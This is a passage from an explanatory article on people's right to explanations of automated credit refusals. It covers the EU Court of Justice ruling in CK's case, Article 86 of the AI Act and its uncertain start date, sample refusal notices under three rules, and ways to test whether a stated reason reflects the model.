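CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer.

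### A formula is not enough either

The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, however complex its system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. "Meaningful" corresponds to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions and to "relevant" in the Romanian one, and the judges treated these meanings as complementary. They meant useful for contesting the decision, which people can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Neither the restated score nor the printout of all the bank's arithmetic meets this standard.

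For cases like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The word "could" leaves the decision to the national court and does not oblige every company to give this kind of answer. The English text of the judgment requires that people understand which of their data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the system used them.

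A formula may still be useful to someone who can check the explanation against it. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally let trade secrets override the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement gives the applicant the explanation and an expert body the means to check it, but it applies only in a dispute.

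### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Unlike the GDPR right, this one is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it also covers decisions a loan officer makes after reading the score.

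Article 86 does not expressly exclude a low score as a reason, so a bank might argue that the score was the main element of its decision. The judgment in CK's case suggests that courts would expect more from an explanation that must be "meaningful", but it interprets a different law.

The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, kept that date for provisions it did not postpone, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it moved the date for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 gives individuals a right instead of setting requirements for the systems, which favours the earlier date. But the right exists only where somebody has used a high-risk system, which favours the later one.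 Applicants can be confident of having this right only from December 2027, whereas the GDPR right already applies.

### The same refusal under three rules

The bank could rewrite its notice as follows. The versions for Regulation B and the GDPR use the comparison with people who narrowly passed, and the version for Article 86 assumes that a loan officer made the final decision.

| Rule | Notice |
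|---|---|
| Regulation B | "We have refused your application. The principal reasons are the amount of your debts and the length of your employment." |
| GDPR, following the judgment | "Our program used your income, debts, time in your job and payment record to calculate a score of 560. We refuse all applications below 600. Your debts cost you the most points compared with people who just passed. With debts of €6,000 or less and everything else the same, you would have got the loan." |
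| Article 86 | "Our program gave your application a score of 560. A loan officer read the score and followed it. The main elements of the decision were your debts and the length of your employment." |

Only the GDPR notice helps her predict the decision on a form with debts of €5,000. The Regulation B notice lists the factors but not the amounts, and she may already have suspected that her debts were a factor. She learns from the Article 86 notice that the officer did not overrule the program, which matters if she wants to know whom to persuade. A lender could easily put all this information in one letter.

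### How well the reason fits the model

The bank can read the reasons directly from the calculation in a points system, but it has to rely on an approximation for a complex model. None of these rules requires the notice to include how often the approximation is wrong, so the applicant can get a specific reason and still learn almost nothing from it.

An auditor could measure whether notices that name debts are informative. Suppose she takes 100 refused applicants whose notices name debts and 100 whose notices do not, with similar scores in both groups. She lowers everyone's debts by a third and reruns the applications. If the model now approves 70 people in the first group and 20 in the second, the notices contain information about whose debts mattered. If it approves 48 and 45, naming debts was close to useless, even though every notice looked specific. The groups need similar scores because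 applicants just below 600 need a smaller improvement to pass.

A counterfactual statement is easier to verify. Before promising that debts of €6,000 would have been low enough, the bank can run its own model on the applicant's form with that amount filled in. Promising that "€6,000 or less" would have been enough takes more checking because, as Günther and colleagues proved, an explanation at one point may reveal nothing about a complex function elsewhere. The bank could test every amount from zero to €6,000 in steps of €100 with only 61 runs. An untested amount in that range would then be unlikely to lead to a refusal for this applicant, but the results wouldn't show how the model treats other people's forms.

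Even a fully tested statement describes only the model that made the original decision. If the applicant spends a year paying off €3,000 and the bank retrains its model in the meantime, the new model may have different requirements. Neither Regulation B nor the judgment obliges the bank to approve her on the basis of the earlier statement.
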